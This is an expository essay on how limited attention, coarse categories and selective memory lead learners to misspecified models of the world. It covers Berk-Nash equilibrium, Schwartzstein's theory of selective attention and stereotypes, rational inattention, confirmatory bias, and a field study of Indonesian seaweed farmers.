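# How limited attention, coarse categories and selective memory lead people to wrong models of the world

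## What a misspecified model is and why its origin needs explaining

In economics and statistics, a learner has a misspecified model when the possibilities they consider do not include the process that actually generates events. For example, suppose a buyer bids for used goods she cannot inspect and assumes that price and quality are unrelated. Owners of good items reject low bids and owners of poor ones accept them, so the quality she gets depends on what she offers. Even if she bids for years, keeps careful records and updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, she will not discover this relationship, because she assigned it zero probability at the start.

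Errors of this kind turn up in many parts of economics. Besides the buyer, *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) discusses a taxpayer who mistakes a progressive tax for a linear one and therefore works too much. Economists and statisticians know a good deal about what such people come to believe once they have a wrong model, but less about how they came to have it. Several economists have looked for the origin of wrong models in the ordinary conditions under which people learn. Joshua Schwartzstein starts from the effort of paying attention, and Nabil Al-Najjar from the wish not to read too much into limited data. Others start from the habit of treating different situations as the same, or from people's tendency to remember some experiences better than others.

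### Models and beliefs

Suppose a learner observes a series of outcomes Y, drawn independently from the same true distribution Q, which she does not know. She has a family of candidate distributions Q_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ, and a prior, which is the probability she gives each candidate before seeing any data. Her model is the support of that prior, which is roughly the set of candidates to which she gives some chance. The model is misspecified if Q is not in this set, and correctly specified otherwise.

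A person can hold a wrong belief without having a misspecified model. Suppose someone thinks that a fair coin probably lands heads 70 percent of the time, but allows that the figure might be 50. Her model is correct because it includes the true figure, and more flips will correct her belief. A misspecified model can include a wide range of possibilities and still omit the true one. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) analyses a version of the buyer's problem in which the buyer's model contains every possible distribution of sellers' asking prices and every possible distribution of the goods' value to her, and omits only the cases in which the two are correlated.

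Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, concede that assuming a learner gives the truth zero probability may look like a knife-edge case, since any positive probability, however small, would lead her to find her error in the long run. They defend the assumption as a fair description of someone to whom that possibility has never occurred.

### Where beliefs settle

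Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each candidate by the probability it gave to the observed data, then rescales the results to add up to one. A candidate that starts with probability zero stays there whatever the data, so, as Fudenberg and Lanzani point out, the standard Bayesian account implies that every misspecification lasts forever.

Beliefs inside the model do move, and Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, established where they go. As data accumulate, the learner's probability concentrates on the members of her model that come closest to the truth, where closeness means a low value of the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

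KL(Q, Q_θ) = E[log(q(Y) / q_θ(Y))]

Here q(Y) is the true probability of an outcome, q_θ(Y) is its probability under the candidate, and the expectation E is taken over the true distribution of outcomes. The divergence is zero when the candidate matches the truth and positive otherwise. A candidate with a low divergence tends to give high probability to what happens, so in large samples the candidate with the smallest divergence, called the best fit, also has the highest likelihood.

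Comparing two candidates is enough to show why Berk's result holds. Each new observation multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of its probabilities under the two candidates. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, and by the law of large numbers the average term approaches the difference between the two divergences. After t observations, the odds in favour of the better-fitting candidate have therefore grown by a factor of about exp(t × difference), so the starting odds soon stop mattering.

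*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) illustrates the result with a coin. The true chance of heads is 0.5, but the learner considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the divergences are about 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, so belief settles on 0.6, which has the smallest. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds of 0.6 against the next-best value, 0.3, have already risen almost 800-fold.

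The learner's confidence grows even as evidence against her conclusion accumulates. After 1,000 flips, 500 heads is more than six standard deviations below the 600 she should expect if the chance of heads were 0.6, and any textbook significance test would reject 0.6. Bayes' rule involves no such test. It compares the possibilities within a model only with one another.

Two members can also fit equally well. If the same learner considers only 0.25 and 0.75, each tail triples the odds in favour of 0.25 and each head divides them by three. A lead of five tails multiplies the starting odds by 243, and a later lead of five heads divides them by 243. Her beliefs never converge, but keep swinging between near-certainty in one value and near-certainty in the other. Berk had already shown that convergence can fail in this way. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional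 Bayesian Statistics*, later extended the main result to much richer models, under conditions on the prior and on the size of the model. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) contains an example in which an arbitrarily small misspecification changes which of the best-fitting members the learner ends up believing, even though the set of best-fitting members stays the same.

### When actions shape the data

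Unlike the beliefs of someone watching a coin land, the buyer's beliefs affect what she observes, because her bids determine which goods she sees. Suppose sellers' own valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 100, every item is worth 20 more to the buyer than to its owner, and owners accept any bid that covers their valuation. Her best bid is 20, which one seller in five accepts, and the items she buys are worth 30 to her on average.

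Because she believes that price and quality are unrelated, she expects the items she buys to be worth 30 on average at any price. A lower bid now looks better to her because she would gain more on each purchase, though she would buy less often, and 15 seems best. But at 15, only the owners of poorer items sell. As these purchases come to dominate her records, her estimate of the average value drops to 27.5, and she cuts her bid again. Her bid eventually settles at about 13.3, and her purchases are then worth about 26.7 on average. She estimates that average correctly but still doesn't realize that a higher bid would bring her better items.

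Esponda and Pouzo call such a resting point a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In it, the learner takes the best actions given her belief, and she puts all probability on the members of her model that best fit the data these actions produce. A Nash equilibrium also requires the best actions given beliefs, but it requires those beliefs to be correct.

The second condition makes the learner's feedback as important as her error, because the same misconception can produce opposite mistakes under different feedback. If the same buyer learns the value of every item, sold or unsold, as she does in the 2016 paper, the average is 70 and a bid of 35 looks best. She then pays too much, whereas before she offered too little.

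Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but it may not settle. In one of their examples, a seller chooses between prices of 2 and 10 and underestimates how steeply demand falls as the price rises. Whichever price she keeps to, her best-fitting estimate makes the other look more profitable. In the only equilibrium, she charges 10 with probability 1/36 and 2 otherwise.

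### The wrong model as an input

All of this starts from a model that the economist chooses for the learner. Nearly any action that would make sense under some belief becomes a Berk-Nash equilibrium if the learner's model contains only that belief. She then has nothing to learn, so the model restates her behaviour without explaining it.

Less extreme choices matter too. Esponda and Pouzo compare two people who both fail to see that the marginal tax rate rises with income. One believes that tax is a fixed share of income. Her best fit is the average rate, which under a progressive tax is lower than the marginal rate, so she works too much. The other believes that tax is a fixed amount plus a fixed share of income. With normally distributed income shocks, her best fit is the true expected marginal rate at her level of effort, so she works exactly as much as she should. Both think the tax is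 linear, but whether this bias does any harm depends on whether they assume the line passes through zero, and the theory of learning doesn't determine which assumption a person makes.

A fair reply to this complaint is that a misspecified model at least ties the learner's opinions to her circumstances. Take an instructor who believes that criticism improves students and praise spoils them. An economist could simply assume this belief, but Esponda and Pouzo derive it by assuming that she does not allow for regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad performance to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a student's two performances are independent, and the instructor criticises the below-average ones and praises the rest. Criticised students then improve by 0.8 of a standard deviation on average, and praised students decline by as much. Her belief in criticism follows from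 what she sees and would change if she saw something else, whereas a belief assumed outright would not. *The Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, by Bohren and Hauser, also shows that the economist's freedom has limits, because only rules for revising beliefs that meet certain conditions can be represented by a misspecified model.

Even so, the instructor's failure to recognize regression to the mean remains an assumption. The 2016 paper addresses the origin of such assumptions in part of a footnote, which lists rules of thumb, complexity, the wish to avoid overfitting (Al-Najjar's explanation) and the effort that attention takes (Schwartzstein's). A decade later, Esponda and Pouzo still explicitly take the learner's model as given, but they now describe the questions of how people come by their models and which wrong ones are likely to persist as part of an emerging strand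 of research. That research also covers people who suspect that their models are wrong. In Lanzani (2025), *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, for example, the decision-maker hedges more when her models explain past observations badly.

### Noticing, grouping and recalling

A person can lose information at several points between an event and a later judgment. She may not notice a feature of the event, so she never stores it and cannot recall it later. She may notice it but group the event with others that differ from it, and remember only their average. Or she may store the event accurately but fail to recall it when she has to decide, even though she might recall it on another occasion.

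Limited attention, coarse categories or selective memory could each have led the buyer to her wrong model. She may never have looked at which owners turned her down. She may keep one overall impression of what sellers offer, whatever the bid. Or she may remember her good purchases more easily than her bad ones, so that the items she remembers seem equally good at every price. Her bids may look the same in all three cases, but a list of refused offers is certain to help her only in the first.

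Losing information does not by itself produce a wrong belief. Suppose someone observes a fair coin and later recalls every head but only half of the tails. Two-thirds of the flips she recalls are heads. If she knows how her memory works, she counts each recalled tail twice and correctly concludes that the coin is fair. She is a sophisticated learner, meaning that she allows for what she has probably missed or forgotten. A naive learner draws inferences as if what she noticed and recalled were all that happened, so she puts the chance of heads at two-thirds. Her prior may well include the value 0.5, and she may apply Bayes' rule correctly, but she ignores how her memory selected the flips she recalls.

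Most of the theories of attention and memory assume naive learners. In Schwartzstein (2014), *Selective Attention and Learning*, the learner does not try to fill in what she did not attend to. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Selective-Memory Equilibrium*, assume that people update on the experiences they recall as if there had been no others. Their main results also hold for people who know that they forget but believe they forget all kinds of experience equally often, provided they draw no conclusions from their own past actions.

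Experiments give this assumption a good deal of support, though not for everyone. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) had participants estimate an unknown quantity from signals, some of which did not appear on their screens. A control group had the same information but saw every signal. A Bayesian would have drawn an inference from the missing signals. Enke reports that a substantial fraction of participants relied only on the signals they saw, and according to a 2017 draft of the article, some others corrected completely for the selection. The experimenter withheld these signals, and people may be better or worse at allowing for signals they have overlooked or forgotten themselves.

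### Three questions

To explain where wrong models come from, we have to explain which errors arise, and the mechanisms above are candidate explanations. Whether an error lasts is a separate question. The coin observer who settles on 0.6 has seen 1,000 flips that look nothing like 0.6, and a real person might grow suspicious, as a pure Bayesian cannot. She might also meet people who earn more than she does because they have a better model, and evolutionary tests of persistence are based on this idea. An error that is easy to make may also be easy to correct, while a rare one may be permanent.

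To predict the buyer's error by deriving her model from her memory, an economist has to specify which experiences she recalls and how often. If the economist chooses those probabilities after seeing her bids, they can be made to explain almost any bid, just as a freely chosen model could. A prediction requires evidence about attention, grouping or recall that is independent of the behaviour being predicted. For example, before buyers make their next bid, the economist could ask them which past offers they remember.

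## How an unnoticed variable produces a wrong model

A patient with recurring headaches may be unable to tell her doctor whether they follow particular foods, because she never suspected an allergy and had no reason to note what she ate. Schwartzstein uses this example to introduce an explanation of how people form wrong models. They tend to notice what they already believe is informative, so when they wrongly dismiss something, they stop collecting the evidence that could change their minds.

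Schwartzstein, who published the theory in 2014, illustrated it in a 2009 draft with a student who is learning to predict whether people will be friendly in conversation. She has two clues, the other person's occupation (professor or not) and the setting (work or play). People are always friendly at play and never at work, whatever their occupation. But the student meets professors mostly at work, so if she tracks occupation and ignores setting, she will conclude that professors are unfriendly.

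### Four theories and a threshold

The outcome y is 1 if the conversation is friendly and 0 if not. The occupation is x and the setting is z. In each period the learner faces some combination of x and z, forecasts y, and then observes y. She does not know θ(x,z), the true probability of a friendly conversation, but she does know g(x,z), the frequency of each combination.

She considers four theories, in which friendliness depends on neither clue, on occupation alone, on the setting alone, or on both. Schwartzstein calls these mental models, but all four are in the support of her prior and so belong to a single model. Her prior probability is π_X that occupation matters and π_Z that the setting matters, and she treats the two as independent. The true theory, that only the setting matters, therefore starts with probability (1 − π_X)π_Z. Within each theory, she thinks the unknown friendliness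 rates could take any value.

This prior would not mislead her if she stored every detail of every conversation. Her forecasts would converge to the truth, and she would also learn that occupation is irrelevant, even though the theory in which both clues matter can match the data equally well. That theory spreads its probability over more possible patterns, so it assigns less probability to the pattern that occurred, and updating by Bayes' rule gradually shifts her belief towards the simpler theory.

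Her memory is less complete than that, because she always encodes y and x but encodes the setting z only if her current probability that it matters is above a threshold b. The threshold represents how busy her mind is. At b = 0 she always notices the setting, and at b = 1 she never does. When she doesn't notice it, she stores a blank, written ∅, rather than inventing a setting. She remembers that she talked to an unfriendly professor, and she knows that she can't remember where.

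The blanks (∅) cover a mixture of work and play, and the mixture differs between professors and other people. She is a naive learner because she mistakenly treats ∅ as a third fixed value of z, with friendliness rates unrelated to those at work and at play.

### Why she settles into noticing or ignoring

As long as the student records only blanks for the setting, her records cannot change her belief about whether it matters. When every entry for z is ∅, the theory that only occupation matters and the theory that both clues matter each have one unknown rate for professors and one for everyone else, so they give the data the same probability. The theory that neither clue matters and the theory that only the setting matters each have a single unknown rate for everyone, so they also give the data the same probability. Her probability that the setting matters therefore stays at π_Z, and if π_Z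 is at or below b, she never looks at the setting, however many conversations she has.

A student who starts above the threshold notices settings at first. In the example she never stops, because everyone at play is friendly and nobody at work is, so no run of conversations can make the setting seem less important than she first thought. Where behaviour is less regular, early coincidences can mislead her. Suppose she starts with π_Z = 0.5 and considers all friendliness rates equally likely, and her first two conversations, one at work and one at play, are with non-professors who are both friendly. The probability of this is 1/4 if the setting matters and 1/3 if it doesn't. Her belief that the setting matters therefore drops to 3/7, or about 0.43, and she stops noticing settings if the threshold b is 0.45.

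She might start recording the setting again later, because more blank records change her estimate of how friendly non-professors are overall, and therefore how much of a coincidence those first two conversations seem. But she can't switch back and forth forever, because she would then record the setting infinitely often, become almost certain that it matters, and stay above the threshold from then on. Schwartzstein proves that, with a constant b, the learner always ends up either noticing z every time or ignoring it every time. The chance that she ends up ignoring it approaches 1 as π_Z falls towards 0 or b rises towards 1.

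Some older findings in psychology fit both halves of this result. Nisbett and Ross observed in 1980 that few insomniacs realize how much an overheated room or a cigarette before bed disturbs their sleep, as one would expect if people rarely detect relationships they had no prior reason to suspect. For the effect of a busy mind, Schwartzstein cites a 1988 experiment by Gilbert, Pelham and Krull. Participants watched silent clips of a visibly anxious woman. The experimenters told half of them that some of the topics she was discussing were upsetting, such as sexual fantasies, and the other half that all were dull, such as world travel. Participants with no other task expected her to be less anxious in future if her topics had been upsetting. Participants with an extra mental task ignored the topics. The experiment supports the assumption that a busy person makes less use of the situation, but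 it took place in a single session and doesn't show whether such a person would remain wrong for years.

### The omitted-variable error

Suppose now that the student has settled on ignoring the setting. Of all her conversations with people of occupation x, a fraction g(z | x) take place in setting z, and a fraction θ(x,z) of those are friendly. By the law of large numbers, the overall share of friendly conversations with these people approaches

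E[y | x] = Σ_z θ(x,z) g(z | x)

and this becomes her forecast in every setting. In the example, the four combinations of occupation and setting have these probabilities:

| | At work | At play | Long-run forecast of friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-professors | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.65 = 0.62 |
| Professors | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.35 = 0.29 |

At a party, then, she gives a professor a 29 percent chance of being friendly, when the professor is certain to be.

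Her forecast is sensible as an average, and someone who couldn't know where a conversation would take place could do no better. But she is badly wrong about the cause. She treats "somewhere" as a single setting, so she thinks she has compared professors and other people under the same conditions. If she had, the comparison would be good evidence about occupation. With only one setting, any theory in which occupation doesn't matter predicts the same friendliness rate for all her blank records. The actual rates are 62 and 29 percent, so she eventually gives such theories almost no probability and becomes certain that occupation influences friendliness.

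One of the theories she discards is the true one. It was in her prior from the beginning, but her version of it treats all the blank conversations as alike, and the records contradict that. She can therefore end up with a wrong model without starting out certain that settings are irrelevant. A low π_Z is enough to stop her looking, and treating the blanks as alike then leads her to reject the true theory.

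The error has the same form as omitted-variable bias in statistics, where a regression credits an included variable with the effect of a missing one. Let x be 1 for professors and 0 for others. Let R be the true effect of being a professor, averaged over the settings in which the student meets professors. Once she ignores z, the effect that she believes in is

R + φ / Var(x)

where φ is the covariance, across settings, between how friendly non-professors are in a setting and how likely a person met there is to be a professor. In the example R is zero. Half of the people she meets at work are professors, against a fifth of those she meets at play, which makes φ equal to −0.075. The variance of x is 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.2275, and the ratio is −0.33, the gap between her two forecasts.

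The second term can outweigh a real effect and reverse its sign. Suppose the pattern of meetings is the same, but non-professors are friendly 20 percent of the time at work and 80 percent at play, and professors are ten percentage points friendlier in both settings. Averaged over settings, non-professors are friendly 57 percent of the time and professors only 47 percent, so the student concludes that professors are ten points less friendly. A classmate with the same prior and the same conversations, but enough attention to notice the setting, learns that professors are ten points friendlier, and more conversations of the same kind would not resolve their disagreement.

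Ignoring a variable can also make people underestimate an effect. If the better leaders in an organisation tend to get the larger and more difficult groups, observers who overlook group size will think leadership matters less than it does. They will overestimate its importance if the better leaders tend to get the easier groups. Even when φ is zero, the learner applies one average effect everywhere, so she overreacts to x in settings where it matters less than usual and underreacts where it matters more. Other economists had already studied this last kind of error by assuming that people lump situations together, whereas Schwartzstein derives the lumping as one possible result of learning.

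The theory still puts fairly tight limits on which errors can last. The student cannot go on thinking that professors are almost never friendly, because 29 percent of the professors she meets are friendly, and she notices when they are. Nor can she go on thinking that professors are friendlier than other people. Whatever she believed at first, any lasting forecast has to match the true distribution of the things she notices. An economist who knows what the student encodes, and how often each combination of occupation and setting comes up, can therefore calculate her error before asking her for a forecast.

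### When attention fluctuates

A fixed threshold is a strong assumption, because even a busy person has idle moments. Schwartzstein also analyses a version in which b varies randomly from period to period, so the learner's probability of noticing z rises smoothly with her belief that it matters. If b is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, this probability equals her belief. A student who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the setting matters notices it in about one conversation in a hundred. Given unlimited time, she notices it infinitely often and eventually discovers that it matters. Her error is therefore no longer permanent, though it may last a very long time.

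How quickly she discovers it depends on a quantity that Schwartzstein calls d:

d = E[log(p(y | x,z) / p(y | x))]

The number d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the best description of them that leaves out the setting, z. It measures how hard the data are to explain without z. In the long run, the gap between her attention and full attention shrinks in proportion to exp(−d × t), where t is the number of periods.

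Because the setting alone determines whether someone is friendly in the example, d equals the uncertainty about the setting that remains once she knows the occupation. With the probabilities in the table and natural logarithms, d is about 0.64. Once she has a good idea of the friendliness rates, each conversation whose setting she notices multiplies the odds that the setting matters by exp(0.64), or about 1.9, on average.

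Suppose another student, an undergraduate, rarely meets professors outside class. Of her conversations, 45 percent are with professors at work and 5 percent are with professors at play, and the figures are reversed for non-professors. If she ignores the setting, she expects 90 percent of non-professors and 10 percent of professors to be friendly, so her error is more than twice as large as the first student's. Yet d is only 0.33, and each conversation whose setting she notices multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, because occupation already predicts friendliness so well for her that the setting adds little. If she met professors only at work and everyone else only at play, her error would be as large as possible, and nothing in her experience could reveal it.

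The rate applies to the late stage of learning, when the student already notices nearly every setting, so it leaves out most of the wait before then. Someone who notices the setting in one conversation out of a hundred will have about a hundred conversations before she records her first setting. That first record teaches her almost nothing, because she does not yet know what to expect in either setting. Two people with the same d may therefore take very different times to find their error if one began with a much lower π_Z.

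Learning which variable might matter does not correct the error at once either. If a doctor suggests an allergy, the patient still can't recall meals that went unnoticed, and so has to keep a food diary. If a friend persuades the student that the setting probably matters, raising the probability she gives it to 0.6, the gap between her forecasts for professors and non-professors falls immediately from 33 points to about 13. She now gives most weight to theories in which the setting matters, but she has no data about work or play, so those theories give her no reason yet to expect less of professors. She needs new conversations to learn what each setting implies.

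Schwartzstein uses baseball as an example of neglect followed by discovery, drawing on Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball*. For decades the people who ran American teams judged batters by their hits and undervalued those who often reached base by drawing walks. The Oakland Athletics began to hire such players in the late 1990s. In 2002 they had the twelfth-largest payroll of the fourteen teams in their league and won the most games. By 2004, after the book came out, players' wages had begun to reflect their ability to get on base.

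The story fits the theory only loosely. Unlike the patient, who lost track of her meals, the teams could look up the relevant statistic for past seasons whenever they became curious. The statistician Bill James had also pointed out the mistake by 1982, but most managers dismissed his argument. This is consistent with the theory if the argument raised their π_Z too little to cross the threshold, but then much of the explanation depends on why they resisted it.

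### Stereotypes

The student's opinion of professors is a stereotype, and the same reasoning applies to opinions about ethnic groups or about men and women. In the older economic theory of statistical discrimination, employers use group averages because the groups differ even after employers account for everything else they can easily observe. Schwartzstein's learner, by contrast, may believe in a difference that would vanish if she accounted for information in front of her. Her belief still has a basis in experience, because her encounters with one group have gone worse on average than those with the other.

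The theory also offers a reason why people pay less attention to individual circumstances when they judge members of groups other than their own. Suppose the student learns about professors and non-professors separately. Her attention to the setting for group j then approaches full attention at the rate exp(−d_j × g_j × t), where g_j is the share of her conversations that are with members of the group and d_j measures how hard their behaviour is to explain without the setting. The product d_j × g_j is about 0.43 for non-professors (0.67 × 0.65) and about 0.21 for professors (0.60 × 0.35), so evidence that the setting matters accumulates about twice as fast for non-professors, whom she meets more often.

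Economists had already recognised that rare contact helps to preserve prejudice. Schwartzstein adds that the variety of contact also matters. Someone who deals with members of another group every day, but always across the same shop counter, has a d_j of zero and will learn nothing about how they behave elsewhere. She could learn more from fewer meetings spread between work and the neighbourhood. This prediction is testable, since variety should matter even between people who have had the same number of contacts.

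A 1992 experiment by Schaller and O'Brien comes close to the situation in the theory. Participants saw 50 records, 25 from each of two groups, of people trying to solve anagrams of five or seven letters. Members of group A solved more anagrams of a given length, but members of group B solved more overall because they more often had the easier length. Participants judged group B to be more intelligent. When the experimenters gave them more time and told them to attend to the length of the anagrams, they judged group A to be more intelligent. So the error depends on how people use a third variable. But participants may have noticed the length, which was in front of them, without working out how to correct for it, and extra time would help with that too.

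The evidence from hiring is even more ambiguous. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés and found that replies depended more on qualifications when the applicant's name sounded white than when it sounded African-American. Employers would respond this way if they held a coarser view of black applicants and therefore read less of their résumés, but Schwartzstein acknowledges other interpretations.

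### How much depends on the assumptions

The naive treatment of blanks is the assumption that most needs testing. A sophisticated student would remember that she meets professors mostly at work. She would treat each blank as a conversation that took place either at work or at play, with probabilities g(z | x). She could then work out that she would see exactly the same rates, 62 and 29 percent, if everyone was friendly at play and nobody was friendly at work. Her average forecasts would match the naive student's, but she would have no reason to be certain that occupation was the cause.

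She might even suspect that she had missed something, since, as Schwartzstein notes, a sophisticated learner could take unexplained variation in y as a sign of an unobserved variable. The average of two different rates is seldom close to 0 or 1, so middling rates are more likely if the setting matters. Suppose that she is sure that occupation matters, gives the setting a probability of 0.2, and considers all friendliness rates equally likely. With the probabilities in the table, a long series of blank records multiplies the odds that the setting also matters by about 2.3, which raises her probability to 0.36, while the naive student's stays at 0.2. If her threshold is 0.3, she starts to notice settings and soon finds her error.

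But this evidence is weak, and more blanks do not strengthen it. The theory that only occupation matters can match any pair of averages perfectly, so the odds never rise by more than that factor of 2.3. A sophisticated student who started below about 0.16 would not look at the setting either. The false certainty about causes therefore requires naivety, but the failure to look depends on it much less. Enke's experiment with missing signals suggests that some people are naive and others sophisticated.

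The theory also assumes that the student always notices occupation, and its predictions would change if she noticed different features. If she always noticed the setting and ignored occupation, she would learn that people are friendly at play and unfriendly at work, and she would make no mistake. If she noticed neither, she would expect everyone to be friendly half the time. Schwartzstein points to evidence that people register age, gender and race almost at once, and suggests that features which are useful in many situations attract attention even where they are useless, partly because noticing them takes less effort with practice. This explanation is plausible but is not part of the formal model. To predict a particular error, an economist first needs to find out which features the people concerned readily notice.

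Whether the learner encodes z depends on how likely she thinks it is to matter, but not on how much it would matter. A student who is 95 percent sure that the setting matters, but only trivially, would notice it, while a patient who sees a 5 percent chance of a dangerous allergy might not notice what she eats. Schwartzstein conjectures that the main results would still hold if encoding also depended on the size of the effect. Learners would then also stop noticing variables that they had correctly found to be of little use, so biased forecasts would be somewhat more common.

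### Rational inattention

The size of an effect is central to rational inattention, an approach that began with work by Christopher Sims in 2003. In *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) describe it as a theory of people who cannot process all available information but choose sensibly what to process. In the standard version, a person can obtain any signal about the state of the world, but the attention it requires is proportional to how much it reduces her uncertainty. She weighs that attention against the better decisions the signal would allow.

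One of their examples is a manager who sets a price when market conditions are uncertain. Let σ² be the variance of those conditions, a the amount by which the best price changes when conditions change by one unit, r the scale of the loss from a wrong price, and λ the cost of information. With normally distributed conditions and quadratic losses, the manager's best level of attention, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

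ξ = max(0, 1 − λ / (2ra²σ²))

If r, σ² and λ are all 1, an effect of a = 1 gets half of full attention, and any effect smaller than about 0.71 gets none. A manager who ignores such a small effect loses a little accuracy, but she knows what she is ignoring and how much it matters, so she is not mistaken about anything.

Rational inattention does not require correct priors, as Maćkowiak and colleagues say explicitly. They add that wrong priors can do extra damage because they also misdirect attention. If the manager wrongly believes that a is zero, her optimal attention under the same formula is zero. Schwartzstein's theory describes what happens to that belief afterwards, which the formula leaves out. In his theory, the learner is still finding out how z affects y, and if she decides not to notice z today, she loses evidence that she would need tomorrow.

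The kind of limit also differs, because Sims limits the amount of information a person can process, however she divides it up, while Schwartzstein limits the number of variables she can encode and does not assume that she chooses them optimally. A fully rational student would consider that the setting might be useful in thousands of later conversations, and if watching it took little effort, she might do so for a week to find out. Schwartzstein's learner never experiments like this. This is a serious gap when a decision comes up often, because a short experiment is then most worthwhile. Those are also the cases in which Maćkowiak and colleagues expect people's choice of information to be closest to optimal.

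Some evidence from small investors suggests that people can neglect a variable for reasons other than sensibly saving effort. Malmendier and Shanthikumar studied recommendations from analysts whose banks have an underwriting relationship with the firm under review, and who tend to be more favourable as a result. Large investors such as pension funds discounted these recommendations, but small investors did not. The effort of looking up an analyst's connections could explain this difference. But small investors also gave no extra weight to analysts who never do such business, even though many of them advertise their independence. Saving effort is a poor explanation for ignoring an advertisement, but investors would naturally ignore it if they had never thought that an analyst's connections mattered.

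Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, distinguish frictions, including search costs and rational inattention, from mental gaps, such as a wrong view of the world or a failure to think of a relevant feature. They found that most highly cited research on consumers who fail to use available information assumes one mechanism without testing it against the others. This matters because making information easier to process should help a consumer who knows what she is missing, but may do nothing for one who believes the information is irrelevant.

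### Confirmatory bias

People may also cling to a wrong belief because they misread the evidence. Rabin and Schrag's *First Impressions Matter* (1999) models a person who at first considers two hypotheses equally likely and then receives a series of signals. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis she currently favours, she sometimes takes it as support. She doesn't know she does this, and she otherwise applies Bayes' rule correctly.

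Suppose that each signal is right 60 percent of the time, and that a person has come to favour the false hypothesis. Without bias, 40 percent of the signals would seem to her to support it. If she misreads a fraction q of the other 60 percent as supporting it too, the share that seems to support it is 0.4 + 0.6q, which is more than half when q is greater than one-sixth. From then on the evidence tends to strengthen her false belief, and with positive probability she ends up almost certain of it, even after an infinite number of signals. Rabin and Schrag distinguish this from the behaviour of someone who stops attending to new evidence once she has made up her mind, which can be consistent with Bayesian reasoning if attending to evidence takes effort.

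First impressions matter in both theories, but Schwartzstein's allows far fewer lasting errors. A student with a strong confirmatory bias who starts out thinking that professors are almost never friendly can explain away each friendly one she meets and grow surer of her belief. Schwartzstein's student can't, because her beliefs determine which variables she records but don't distort what she records about them. An experimenter could tell the two students apart by asking each what share of the professors she has met were friendly. Schwartzstein's student, who ignores settings, should give roughly the right answer, 29 percent, and be wrong only about the reason, while the student with confirmatory bias should give a figure that is too low.

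## Evidence on what people fail to notice

If people learn only about what they notice, their lasting mistakes should involve things they cannot describe when asked. Most other explanations of persistent error don't predict whether people can report what they do. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, tested this prediction on seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia.

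### Seaweed farmers and the size of their pods

Farmers there have grown seaweed since the early 1980s, and those in the study had 18 years of experience on average. They cut seaweed from the last harvest into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water, and harvest them 35 to 40 days later. Among other things, they decide how large to cut the pods and how far apart to space the pods and the lines.

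In 2007 the researchers interviewed 489 farmers from seven villages. Nearly all could state the distance between their lines and had an opinion about the best distance between pods. But 86 percent could not say how large their pods were, and 87 percent would not guess what size would be best. When the researchers measured the plots, the average pod weighed 106 grams. Pod size varied much more from farmer to farmer than the distance between pods did, with a standard deviation of 27 percent of the average, against 10 percent for distance.

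The article adapts Schwartzstein's theory to a farmer who decides what is worth attending to. Farmers who doubt that pod size matters cut their pods haphazardly every season. The resulting variation could show them whether size matters, but they do not remember the sizes.

To find out how much the farmers were losing as a result, the team ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. For 65 of them, the farmers cut pods as usual, and the team sorted the pods into small, medium and large and planted each size on separate lines. For the other 52, the team planted pods of fixed weights, mostly between 90 and 210 grams, and also compared spacings of 15 and 20 centimetres.

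In the sorting trials, the median farmer could raise income by an estimated 7 percent by moving from the average size to the best of the sizes already in use, and by 23 percent by moving from the worst to the best. In the fixed-weight trials, which covered a wider range, the estimated gain from moving away from the usual average size was 38 percent, with a confidence interval from 24 to 59. These are projections from the trial harvests at past prices, because the researchers did not collect data on later incomes. By contrast, the better spacing was 15 centimetres for 80 percent of the farmers, and most of them already used it.

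### Seeing the results and seeing a summary

The farmers helped to plant, weigh and harvest the trial lines, so they had all the raw results. In April and May 2008 the researchers measured their pods again, along with those of farmers who had not had a trial. They then gave each trial farmer a simple table of results from the farmer's own plot, discussed it, and pointed out which size had done best. They measured the pods once more about two months later. The table below gives the effect of taking part compared with having no trial, with standard errors in brackets.

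| | After the trial | After the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers reporting a change of method | +7 points (6) | +16 points (7) |
| Average pod weight | −2 g (4.4) | +7 g (4.1) |

The trial alone had no detectable effect. The summary seems to have had one, but the evidence is fairly weak. The 7-gram difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, and it is not significant even at that level when Hanna and colleagues control for fixed differences between farmers. The change in pod weight between the two visits is clearer (p = 0.003). Average weight is also an imprecise measure of learning, because the best size differed from plot to plot. In the fixed-weight trials, only about 55 percent of farmers learned that they should cut larger pods, so increases and decreases may have cancelled out. Average weight in those trials rose by a statistically insignificant 2 grams, compared with 11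 grams in the sorting trials.

The article lists five predictions, but it was published six years after the fieldwork, so the order of the fieldwork is a better guide to whether the predictions came before the results. The researchers surveyed farmers to find out what they did not know, and only then ran trials to measure the resulting losses. They scheduled separate visits to distinguish the effect of the trial from that of the summary. They suspected that farmers would neglect pod size because farmers elsewhere in Indonesia had ignored advice about it, not because the theory implied it. The survey measured this neglect, and its results correctly predicted where the losses would be. But the trials covered only two decisions, one that farmers noticed and one that they did not, and the two differ in other ways.

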